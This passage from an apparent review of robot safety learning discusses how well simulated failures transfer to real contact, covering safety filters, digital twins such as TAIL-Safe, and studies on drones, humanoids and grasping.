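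Keeping the filter is sensible but does not settle the objection, because real filters sometimes fail, for example by guarding the wrong object. A policy that has learned to avoid needing corrections is a useful backup when that happens, and in the drone experiment such a policy performed only slightly worse.

### How well simulated failures match real contact

TAIL-Safe's digital twin reproduces shapes and positions but not friction or force. Ahmed and Begum found that it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Such errors are more dangerous than wrongly predicting failure. They occurred with rigid objects, and soft or wet ones would probably cause more.

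In *ENPIRE*, all three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of the three failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts. Filters also protect less well in more realistic conditions, even when the robot touches nothing. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prepared policies for a real drone in a more realistic simulator with added noise, and violations occurred in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps during filtered training.

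Failures that depend on geometry carry over better from simulation to real robots. In *CBF-RL*, a humanoid trained in simulation avoided real obstacles and climbed real stairs without a runtime filter, although the paper gives no failure rate. Its safety rules depended only on distances to an obstacle or the next step. The real-robot results for Failure-Aware RL provide little evidence on such transfer, because its world model for those tests learned from failures staged on the real arm.

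A simulator is therefore a good place for a robot to learn when its arm will miss the cup or hit the wall. To learn how a cup slips or spills, the robot needs some real contact. Engineers can make this fairly harmless by using cold water, a plastic cup and a gripper with limited force. But plastic does not slip or break like glass, so the safety margin for a glass cup should be wider than these tests suggest.
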